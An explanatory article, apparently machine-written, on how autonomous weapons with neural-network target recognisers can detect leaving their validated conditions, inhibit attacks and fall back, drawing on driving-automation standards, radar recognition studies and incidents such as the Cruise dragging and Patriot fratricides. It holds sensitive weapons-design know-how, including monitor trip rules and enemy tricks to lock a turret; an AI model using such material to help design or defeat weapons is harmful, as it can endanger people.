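# Holding fire and fallback modes when a weapon leaves its validated conditions

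## Validated conditions, and what a car does when it leaves them

Some weapons carry a recogniser, software that labels what their sensors detect as a target or as something else. In newer designs the recogniser is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from thousands of labelled examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. Developers and military testers test it in certain places, seasons and times of day, and against certain types of vehicle. The weapon's validated conditions are the ranges in which they found that it performed as claimed.

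In war, a weapon may meet conditions outside the ranges it was validated for. A munition tested over dry grassland may arrive over snow, or encounter an enemy vehicle missing from its training images. Silent operation means that the weapon carries on in such conditions with no warning and no change of mode. The alternative is an engagement inhibition, an automatic block on attacking that a monitored condition triggers. The condition might be a position outside an agreed area, a failed sensor, or an image unlike anything in the training data. An inhibition only stops the weapon from attacking for now. A munition in the air still has a live warhead and limited fuel, so its designers also need a fallback, a planned course of action for after the inhibition trips. Automated driving has a well-developed scheme for this, with its own standards, which makes it a useful starting point.

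### The stages of an engagement

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area in search of targets, in this example armoured vehicles. An engagement, meaning one attack from start to finish, begins with detection, when a camera or radar returns a signal that stands out from the surrounding ground. The software then tracks the object by linking successive readings into a single path, so that a lorry that passes behind a barn still counts as the same lorry when it comes out. Next, the software classifies the object by giving it a label, such as tank, lorry or tractor. The decision to attack depends on the label, but the object must also be inside the permitted area, and people nearby may rule the attack out. If the decision is to attack, the munition dives, its sensor holds on the object during the last seconds, and the warhead detonates on impact.

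The software uses the learned recogniser mainly for classification. It often uses it for detection too, because many modern networks find and label objects in a single pass, and it may use it again in the dive, when it has to match a close-range image with the object it selected from further away. An error at any of these stages can affect the ones that follow. An operator who decides whether to attack may catch a wrong label if the picture on the screen is good enough. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the definition in US Directive 3000.09 the most commonly cited, and under it an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator. In such a weapon, only whatever safeguards the designers built in can stop a wrong label from leading to an attack.

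### Why test results do not travel

Radar imaging is an example with public results. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years researchers have measured vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and neural networks now score about 99% on its standard test. The test is mild because the radar views the vehicles from nearly the same angle as in training, 15 degrees below the horizontal instead of 17.

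In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) widened that gap using ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle at downward angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Every network trained on the same number of images, regardless of angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Guessing would give 2.5%. Accuracy also varied between angle pairs with the same gap. Networks scored about 71% when trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, but no network trained at other angles reached 42% at 60 degrees, even when it had trained at 45. A tester therefore cannot draw a margin of fixed width around the tested angles and call everything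 inside it valid.

Physics accounts for part of this. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a fairly small change of angle may alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer image set, reported that angle affected recognition more than the radar's frequency band or polarisation did, and found no good method for handling changes of angle or scene.

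A change of ground lowered accuracy even more. Shaya's network trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but 22.8% on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time on familiar scenes, and 6.9% of the time on new ones. Blanking out the background instead raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8%. The network had learned the ground around each vehicle along with the vehicle, which could not be seen from its score on familiar scenes. A larger network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8% on the new scenes.

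Shaya gave the network training images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle, and the network assigned most of their images to types that did have them. A weapon with a thorough library of tanks and a thin library of farm machinery could similarly mistake a tractor for a tank. If it then attacked the tractor, that would be an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

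These percentages will not hold for any particular weapon. Telling target from non-target may be easier than choosing among 40 similar vehicles. Shaya also held the amount of training data fixed, so the results are not evidence against collecting more images at more angles. The direction of the effect is still well established. The networks returned a label for every image, whether their accuracy was 26% or 99%.

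### How a car leaves its design conditions

Carmakers have the same difficulty with fog, roadworks and unfamiliar streets. Their vocabulary comes from J3016, a document that the engineering association SAE International also publishes jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* contains the 2021 joint text.

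The scheme starts from the operational design domain. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) quotes J3016, which defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". The domain can include limits on weather, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. One system may drive only in traffic jams on motorways, another only within a mapped city centre. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the domain as the boundary within which the system must work properly. The domain is therefore a statement of design intent, and it can differ from the validated conditions, in which testing has shown that the system works.

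J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and responsibility for fallback changes between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must take over when it cannot continue. A Level 4 system must be able to handle that situation without a person taking over.

Suppose a Level 3 system is driving a car through a motorway traffic jam when the jam clears. The car is about to leave its operational design domain, so the system issues a request to intervene. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel. J3016 calls this person the fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary of automated mobility, describes someone qualified and able to drive, and receptive to such requests. If the handover works, the car need not stop.

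When no one takes over, or when the system is Level 4 and has no one to ask, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, the actions that bring it to a stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard numbered 23793-1, gives examples of what can set the manoeuvre off:

- a failure in the driving system or in the vehicle;
- the risk that the system will leave its operational design domain;
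- at Level 3, a user who does not respond to the request to intervene.

Under the standard, the manoeuvre is only for cases in which the system cannot go on driving. A pause for a temporary change in the surroundings, within the domain, does not count. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal operation automatically. The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, so the car does not brake hard by default. It may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in its lane, if that lowers the risk. The simplest types are a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and more demanding ones end on the road shoulder.

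The manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Its form depends on the car and the place. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) says that a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may pull over to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might best halt on the spot.

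Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* that a minimal risk condition also helps justify limiting safety claims to the operational design domain. A manufacturer can do this only if the car has some way to stay inside the domain, and stopping is one. They also call for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because different failures leave the car with different abilities.

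J3016 allows a system to operate temporarily outside its domain while it performs the fallback. The fallback therefore has to work in conditions the normal driving function was not designed for, as it does for a munition that turns for home in thick cloud. ISO 23793-1 does not cover how the car detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible causes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) splits the safety argument for leaving the domain into several claims: the car measures the conditions correctly, it classifies them as an exit, and the exit leads to the manoeuvre. A car may meet weather it was not built to tolerate and fail to measure or classify it correctly, and then even a well-designed manoeuvre never starts. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can also detect that a vehicle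 brakes less well than it should, but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, keeping to less hazardous conditions and stopping altogether.

The terminology is still changing. In June, UN News (2026) reported the adoption of the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, the rules require a system that relies on a fallback user to check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user does not respond, the car goes to a "mitigated risk condition". A drafting record at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the same phrase as a replacement for "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table.

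### What counts as minimal risk

Deciding which stopped states count as a minimal risk condition is harder than naming it. J3016 lets the condition vary with the failure, the domain and the circumstances. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objects in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system always reaches it. A car that can only brake to a halt in its own lane would then qualify as Level 4, although that car has long been the standard example of Level 3.

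Smith proposes two terms in place of one. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state that the driving system can reach, given its own limits and those of the vehicle and the road. The expected minimal risk condition is the state that it should reach given only the limits of the vehicle and the road, which at a minimum means stopping outside the active lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings make that impossible. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane satisfies both definitions, since no driving system could do better. If a deer strike knocks out the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can attain, but it has still failed to reach the expected condition, which is a stop on the shoulder. Smith does not think that every such failure deserves blame. He also concedes that the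 line between driving system and vehicle is hard to draw, and asks which side a brake actuator would fall on.

The distinction also applies fairly well to weapons. A manufacturer could describe almost any behaviour after an inhibition as the best its munition can do. A buyer who wants more than that has to specify the expected behaviour first, based on the airframe, the warhead and the surroundings, and then ask whether the software can deliver it.

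Reaching a minimal risk condition does not make a vehicle safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A car that has stopped in the fast lane after dark may well pose such a risk.

Stolte and colleagues use the safe state to sort out three terms that engineers had used loosely. Let f be a combination of faults. They set o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function, and o(f) = −1 in every other case. A system is then:

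- fail-operational for f if o(f) = 1 and it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should;
- fail-degraded for f if o(f) = 1 but its performance is below that level, as with an engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed;
- fail-safe for f if o(f) = 0, meaning that it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition that is safe.

The system is fail-unsafe where o(f) = −1. Each label applies to a particular combination of faults and a particular level of the machine. Stolte and colleagues take a steering system with two electric motors, one of which develops a fault and goes slack. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. By the same reasoning, a recogniser that switches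 itself off may be fail-safe as a component while the munition carrying it, still flying and armed, is not.

These terms do not fully cover a system that leaves its validated conditions, because their definitions concern faults and presume that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and taken full account of its technical limits. A recogniser over unfamiliar snow has no fault, since every part works as built, but it may have reached a limit that nobody wrote down. A weapon can therefore be fail-safe against every listed fault and still attack the wrong vehicle.

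### What a weapon can fall back to

The scheme has had less use outside road traffic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general and observes that nobody had extended them beyond their automotive form. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a choice for cars between continuing in a reduced mode and only coming to a stop. The same choice exists for weapons, except that a munition in flight cannot stop and often has no safe state to reach.

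Holding fire means the weapon does not attack, whatever label the recogniser gives. Operator designation is a degraded mode in which the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. Loitering or returning keeps the munition in the air, either waiting over an area or flying back to a recovery point, until conditions improve or someone takes control of it. Self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make the munition inoperable, so it no longer threatens people who come across it later.

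## Why a weapon often has no safe state to fall back to

Stopping works as a fallback for a car for three reasons. The brakes hold the car in place without fuel or further decisions by the software. A stopped car does little further harm. And nobody is attacking it, so other drivers slow down or steer past. Stopping also gives a person time to help. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) reports that every company that runs driverless cars relies on remote staff, who interpret confusing scenes for the car or drive it from a distance.

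Most weapons lack at least one of these properties. Cars sometimes lack one too, and their failures are much better documented.

### When stopping does harm on the road

Phantom braking is an emergency stop for an obstacle that does not exist. Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, sorted the 2023 crashes of driverless cars in California into four groups. The largest, at 50%, was possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for nothing and the vehicle behind hit it. Only about 30% of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though shadows and low sun are suspected, and Cummings knows of no way to prevent them. Phantom braking also affects ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, and US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla after several deaths and serious injuries.

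The comparison of 50% with 30% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares shares of crashes. A driverless car that rarely caused other kinds of crash would have a high share of rear-end strikes even if it braked no more oddly than a person. The word "possible" also matters, because the crash reports do not establish in each case that the obstacle was imaginary. Still, a sudden halt in moving traffic endangers people who had no part in the decision to stop.

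A worse case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the lane of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again towards the kerb with the woman still underneath, because its software had classified the crash as a side impact and begun a minimal risk manoeuvre.

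The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, which triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator in January 2024, confirms that the car moved forward after the first impact and dragged the woman for about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, so it had no reason to overstate the dragging. Its task was to examine what Cruise had told officials, and it left the safety of the vehicles to engineers.

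Accounts differ on what the car had predicted. Cummings writes that it predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up anyway. In Koopman's timeline, 7.7 seconds before impact the car predicted only that the woman would cross its lane, which she did. At 4.8 seconds, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. It predicted its own collision 0.41 seconds ahead. Koopman cites Exponent's report page by page, so his version is safer to rely on.

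Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car carried out its planned fallback, but based on a wrong assessment of what had just happened. The car could reach the condition Smith expects, a stop outside the active lane, and trying to get there caused part of the harm. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably struck, the car should not have moved again without approval from its remote staff.

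A weapon's fallback can go wrong in the same way. To turn back, divert or come down on open ground safely, the software has to judge the surroundings. After an inhibition, the software's picture of those surroundings may be what is in doubt.

### What stands in the way for a weapon

A weapon may have no safe state for three reasons. It may be physically unable to stop, it may leave a hazard behind when it stops, or it may let an incoming attack through by not firing.

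A ground turret can stop at once, and so can the rapid-firing gun that a warship uses against missiles in the last seconds of their approach. A sea mine is already still. A munition in flight cannot stop, although some can stay in the air much longer than others. Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars and dives on them, can fly for more than two and a half hours (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). HARM, an American missile fired at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. If a Harpy is prevented from attacking early in its flight, there is therefore time to act, provided that someone can reach it. Scharre cautions that recalling one in the air may not be possible, and operators cannot recover it for reuse.

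A cruise missile on its final run can hit the target or hit something else. Scharre repeats a pilot's account of a weapon that was diverted safely. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched an AGM-130 at the reported position of a mobile radar in Serbia. The AGM-130 is a guided bomb that a crew member steers using an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact, the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of a church and nothing identifiable as a radar. The diversion depended on a working video link, a person who was watching, and an empty field within reach, which there might not have been over a town.

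The second obstacle, the hazard left behind, is smallest where people can reach the weapon. A turret that stops firing is still loaded, but its crew can unload it or cut its power. Scharre counts this physical access among the main protections in today's automated defences, along with wired connections that do not depend on radio. A loitering munition that abandons its attack still comes down with its warhead and may be left as an unexploded munition. A sea mine that holds fire stays in the water with its charge, unsupervised.

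A weapon can be a hazard without attacking anyone. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a mad guard dog when it behaves wrongly and no longer responds to commands. Friendly forces would have to avoid it as they would a minefield, but it could deny them a much wider area. He credits the point to John Borrie of the UN's disarmament institute. A munition that has switched off its attack function but cannot report this has much the same effect, because nobody nearby can rely on it being off.

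Scharre illustrates the third obstacle with a comparison from finance. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Traders can tolerate a halt because it binds all of them at once. In war no one can impose a pause on both sides, so when a weapon stops, the enemy can keep fighting.

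Holding fire can be fatal when a gun is defending a ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, which leaves hardly any time to find out why the gun isn't firing. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with a mode in which people supervise but do not approve each shot, because a large enough salvo could overwhelm operators who had to approve every one. Whether a ground turret faces the same problem depends on what it guards against. Scharre argues that the time it takes to ask an operator is marginal when the targets are people on foot.

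An enemy may also cause the stop. Scharre calls exploiting a system's predictable reactions "behavioral hacking." If a turret locks whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar, smoke or a painted sheet might be enough to lock it. Road users have little reason to do this to a car, so carmakers can mostly design the fallback without an opponent in mind.

The table sets the five weapons beside a car. It describes typical cases, and a particular design may do better or worse.

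| | Can it stop and stay stopped? | Hazard left after the stop | Cost of not firing | Nearest thing to a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, for comparison | Yes | Usually low; high in fast traffic or with someone underneath | None | Stopped out of the traffic |
| Ground turret | Yes | A loaded gun, which its crew can unload | High if rockets or drones are incoming, otherwise low | Gun locked, with an operator able to take over |
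| Ship's close-in defence gun | Yes | Low, with the crew on board | Possibly the ship and its crew | Holding fire when nothing is incoming; none during an attack |
| Loitering munition | No, but it can circle until its fuel runs out | A live warhead wherever it comes down | Usually a missed target | Recovery, if it is built for that; otherwise an inert warhead on open ground |
| Cruise missile past its last turn | No | Warhead and leftover fuel at the point of impact | Usually a missed target | Impact on empty ground or water, if any is in reach |
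| Sea mine | It is already still | A live charge that stays in the water | Usually one ship gets past | A charge that has become inert, if the design allows it |

In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, the ship's gun cannot be fail-safe while a missile is approaching, because shutting it down would expose the crew. It can only keep working, perhaps less well, or be unsafe. An hour earlier, with no threat nearby, the same gun with the same fault could have shut down without risk to anyone. Whether a safe state exists can therefore depend on what the enemy is doing, which the weapon's designers do not control and its sensors may not detect.

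A loitering munition, by contrast, may have a safe state, but it takes time to reach. After its attack is inhibited, the munition remains an armed aircraft flying over people, with a recogniser that may be unreliable, until it lands or becomes inert. The length of that interval matters as much as the state at the end of it.

Whether a fallback state is safe also depends on whose safety is meant. Carmakers mean the safety of everyone on or near the road. Preventing a weapon from firing protects the people it might have hit by mistake, but with a defensive gun it moves the risk to the people the gun defends. Designers who call holding fire safe are therefore judging whose risk counts.

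### Whether halting is itself a failure

In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper published by the Munich research institute fortiss in August 2026, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues examine which civilian engineering methods armed forces can adopt. Classical safety engineering halts a system that meets conditions outside its validated envelope, which they accept suits many civilian machines. In defence and crisis management, they argue, continuing to operate in a degraded state is often preferable, since "inaction can itself be a mission failure". They want systems that can adjust, while running, how much risk they accept. For some systems, even a degraded mode may not be enough. A crewed aircraft that loses a vital function may crash, so that function may have to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

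They support the claim with reasoning but give no cases of missions lost through halting. The claim is also not an argument for attacking on doubtful data. Elsewhere in the paper, Sofia and colleagues say that when the link to the operator fails or the system's confidence drops, a fallback that is specified in advance and "cautious by default" should take over and return control to the operator as soon as it can. They also want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail, while people keep authority over lethal force.

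These positions are compatible if flying and attacking are treated as separate functions. A drone with an unreliable recogniser can keep navigating, filming and reporting with its attack function off. The adjustable risk level is harder to defend if it applies to the attack itself, because raising it in flight would mean attacking on a weaker match. The radar networks that Shaya tested kept labelling every image even where they were mostly wrong.

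Scharre, writing at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gives reasons for a different default in weapons that attack. He describes three rules that an uninhabited vehicle could follow when it loses contact with its controllers:

- Fail-safe: it attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- Fail-dangerous: it attacks only authorised targets, but may use limited, proportional lethal force in self-defence.
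- Fail-deadly: it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

His "fail-safe" is weaker than Stolte and colleagues' definition. A vehicle under that rule may still carry out an attack after losing contact, as a cruise missile does today. The rule restricts who may choose the target but does not guarantee a harmless end state. It also does not help if a poor recogniser picks the wrong object at the authorised place.

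Scharre thinks the value of supervised defensive autonomy is clear and the value of fully autonomous offensive weapons much less so. He argues that crewed vehicles close behind could usually approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming. He also weighs weapons by their damage potential, the harm that a failing weapon can do before anyone corrects it. An autonomous drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until the missiles run out, and a shared flaw could produce the same failure across a whole fleet. He concludes that the military need for autonomous weapons would have to be quite high to justify such risks. Holding fire removes most of this damage potential, and a missed target can often be attacked later, but an unintended engagement cannot be reversed.

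He does not claim that restraint is always safest, and he accepts in a note that a fail-deadly design may sometimes carry less overall risk for friendly forces. His disagreement with Sofia and colleagues is therefore narrower than it appears from their slogans. It is about who is harmed when the weapon does not fire, and how soon.

The argument for continued operation is strongest for the ship's gun under attack and for a turret that protects a base against rockets, because people can die within seconds if the defence stops. A person can still supervise the weapon while it keeps operating. C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it will not fire, and an operator confirms each target.

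The argument is weaker when the incoming threat may not be real. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Patriot units then went to standby to prevent automatic engagements, which worked as a way to hold fire for about a week. On 2 April a battery's crew left this safe state because their radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator brought the system to ready, apparently without realising that in its current mode this amounted to an order to fire. The system launched a missile that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

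For a loitering munition, not attacking is usually the right choice, even though it may waste the munition and lose the opportunity. The exception is an attack that protects someone else. If a Harpy is sent to destroy a radar so that aircraft can pass, stopping the attack may expose the aircrews to the missiles that the radar guides. Although the Harpy is an offensive weapon, holding fire in this case can endanger people as immediately as it does with a ship's gun. A buyer would have to consider that use separately, and might prefer to delay the aircraft rather than allow the attack.

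If a cruise missile's recogniser fails over unfamiliar ground on the way to a building, flying on to the stored coordinates may be a reasonable fallback, because a person chose the place. This requires that the missile's navigation is sound and that the recogniser was only refining the aim. A missile sent to find a moving vehicle has no such coordinates, so there is a good case for diverting it to empty ground if any is within reach. A sea mine rarely has to fire by a deadline, and letting a doubtful ship pass does little harm compared with sinking a ferry. However, a mine that holds fire still leaves an explosive charge in the water.

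## How a weapon detects that it has left its limits and trips an inhibition

A munition can divert or hold fire only if an onboard monitor detects that conditions have changed. This component checks whether the weapon is still within its stated limits and can trigger an inhibition. ISO's standard for cars does not cover this step, so weapon designers have no agreed method from carmaking to copy.

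### From a stated limit to a blocked attack

A monitor needs a stated limit, a signal to check against it, an update rate for the signal, a rule for tripping, a response and a deadline. For a loitering munition that may attack only inside a mapped area, the limit is the area's boundary, and the signal is the munition's position from satellite navigation, updated once a second. The monitor trips after three positions in a row outside the boundary. The response is to block the dive and keep the warhead from arming. The deadline is the earliest moment the munition could attack something outside the area.

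Suppose a munition flies at 40 metres a second, and its monitor reads the position every second and trips on the third reading outside the boundary. If the munition crosses the boundary just after a reading, up to a second passes before the first reading outside, two more before the third, and perhaps 0.2 seconds before the inhibition takes effect. The munition covers up to 128 metres, or 608 metres if it gets a new position only every five seconds. The designers can move the line at which the monitor trips that far inside the real boundary, with an allowance for position errors. Otherwise they have to accept that an attack might begin outside the area.

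ASTM's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to work out these delays, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For example, a rule that needs three seconds of readings cannot stop a dive that lasts two seconds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robot safety, notes that monitoring gives little protection when it detects a deviation too late.

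The trip rule also has to cover lost signals. If the receiver loses its satellites, a rule that waits for three positions outside the boundary never trips, because no positions arrive. A more cautious rule treats a missing or implausible reading as one outside the boundary. F3269 calls for a separate component that checks data before the monitor uses it. This component can reject a compass heading above 360 degrees and compare independent readings with a model of how the aircraft moves. A position that jumps 500 metres in one second would fail that check on a munition flying at 40 metres a second, but a slow drift produced by an enemy transmitter might pass.

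### Which limits a weapon can measure

*Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) gives radar engineers a sequence of questions that also suits weapons. Can the system observe the limit directly? If not, can it estimate the limit from something else? Failing that, would any sign show that the limit has been broken, such as a jump in false alarms when the weather is not what the designers assumed? If all three answers are no, the engineers have to redesign the system to make other data available.

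The table applies these questions to a munition with a camera or radar. The last column lists typical weaknesses, some of which a particular design may avoid.

| Limit | Signal on board | How the weapon obtains it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time or time of day | Clock | Direct | Small errors that build up |
| Permitted area | Satellite or inertial position | Direct | Jamming, false signals, drift |
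| Height and viewing angle | Altimeter and attitude sensors | Direct | Height above sea level is not height above the ground |
| Working sensors | Self-test, temperature, missing images | Direct | A dirty lens can pass a self-test |
| Contact with the operator | Time since the last valid message | Direct | The cause of the silence is unknown |
| Visibility | Contrast and edges in the image | Inferred | A plain snowfield can resemble fog |
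| Steady track | Smoothness of the object's path | Inferred | A swerving vehicle resembles a bad track |
| Reliable labels | The recogniser's confidence | Inferred | Confidence can be high on a wrong label |
| Familiar scenes and objects | Distance from the training data | Inferred | Unfamiliarity and error do not always coincide |
| No civilians inside a building | None | Not available on board | An empty-looking roof proves nothing |
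| No vehicle types missing from the tests | None | Not available on board | The recogniser gives a missing type a listed label |

Some of the dangers in Shaya's radar tests fall in the upper half of the table. A munition that has its height and its distance to an object can calculate the downward angle, and a monitor can block attacks at untested angles. Ground cover is harder to check, because the munition would have to either rely on a land-cover map loaded before launch, which may be out of date and show grass where there is now snow, or infer the ground cover from the same image it is trying to interpret.

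Designers sometimes state a limit but have no signal to show when it has been crossed. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Their stated conditions included a range of approach positions and attitudes, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor for these conditions checked only position and attitude, because the image collection had no weather records. They then added fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images. The monitor could not detect these changes because the recorded positions stayed the same. A second monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness, and flagged extreme values. A third examined the network's internal values.

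Only 7,868 of Dario and colleagues' 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay within the stated approach positions and attitudes, and the team removed the rest. Weapon developers could make the opposite mistake by setting a wide limit and training mostly on a small part of the range it allows. A monitor that enforces that limit would then let the weapon operate in conditions for which it had little training data.

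An inferred signal also takes time to become reliable. Cox and colleagues built an example monitor that checks whether a radar produces too many false detections. The radar cannot count them because it does not know where the real targets are, so the monitor estimates how likely each detection is to be real from how smoothly it continues the target's path. In a simulation with 8 false detections among 1,000, the monitor needed about 800 detections before it was 95% confident that the false detection rate was below its limit of 1.8%. At one detection a second, that would take more than 13 minutes, about three times as long as a HARM missile flies. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that a real application would need a faster estimator.

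Scores for unfamiliar inputs measure how far an image is from the recogniser's training images. The simplest uses the recogniser's confidence in its top label, with a low value as a warning. Others compare the network's internal representation of an image with those of its training images and flag the image if the distance is too great. *CORE* (2026) compares 17 scores, and their ranking changes from one set of unfamiliar images to the next, so designers cannot choose the best one without knowing what the weapon will encounter. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested whether a flag predicts an error on radar images of vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy noise added, and set the distance threshold to flag about 1% of similar images.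 On clean simulated images, four networks flagged between 48% and 92%, yet accuracy remained high. On real radar images from the same angles, they flagged 16% to 32%, and accuracy was lower. A weapon that held fire on every flag would therefore have done so more often on the clean simulated images, which it labelled more accurately, than on the real ones. Some recognisers can also decline to label an image. A monitor that relies on the recogniser's internal values can be wrong when the recogniser is.

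### A signal that hovers at its limit

A signal usually crosses its limit several times before it settles on one side. Suppose a weapon is validated for visibility of at least 2.0 kilometres, and a monitor estimates visibility once a second. Over 12 seconds the readings are 2.3, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.6. The table shows how four rules handle these readings.

| Rule | Seconds in which attacks are blocked | Changes between blocked and free |
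|---|---|---|
| Block below 2.0, release at 2.0 or more | 2, 4 to 6, and 8 | 6 |
| Block after three readings in a row below 2.0, release at 2.0 or more | 6 | 2 |
| Block after three readings in a row below 2.0, release at 2.5 or more | 6 to 9 | 2 |
| Block after three readings in a row below 2.0, release only by an operator | 6 to 12 | 1 |

The first rule switches six times, and F3269 advises designers to prevent such frequent switching, called chattering. Chattering mainly disturbs the controls on an aircraft, but on a weapon it also creates short periods in which the weapon can attack. The munition is free to start a dive in seconds 3 and 7, although conditions have hardly changed since the monitor last blocked it.

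Requiring several bad readings in a row, known as persistence, stops a single bad reading from tripping the monitor, but it delays the block. In the example, this delay meant the munition could attack during seconds 4 and 5, when visibility was already below the limit. Under the second rule the block also lasts only one second, because a single good reading lifts it. The third rule sets the release level above the trip level, which is known as hysteresis and keeps the block in place until visibility has clearly improved.

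The fourth rule latches the monitor, so it stays tripped whatever the signal does next. Carmakers also use latches, such as the minimal risk manoeuvre in ISO's standard. Autoware's *Fail-safe*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, describes a latch that lets a comfortable stop turn into an emergency stop but not the reverse. F3269 is more permissive and lets the monitor hand control back when behaviour becomes acceptable.

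A latch suits a failed sensor, or a recogniser that has begun to label scenery as vehicles, because a few good readings do not show that the problem has gone. It is less suitable for a temporary cause such as a passing cloud. On a munition with no data link, a latch that only an operator can release ends the attack permanently, so the decision to use one also affects which fallback comes next.

### A simple component that can take over

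Engineers can test a clock or a position check far more thoroughly than a neural network. Runtime assurance therefore lets a complex component that nobody can fully verify control the system, while a simple, verified monitor checks it and can switch control to a simple, verified backup.

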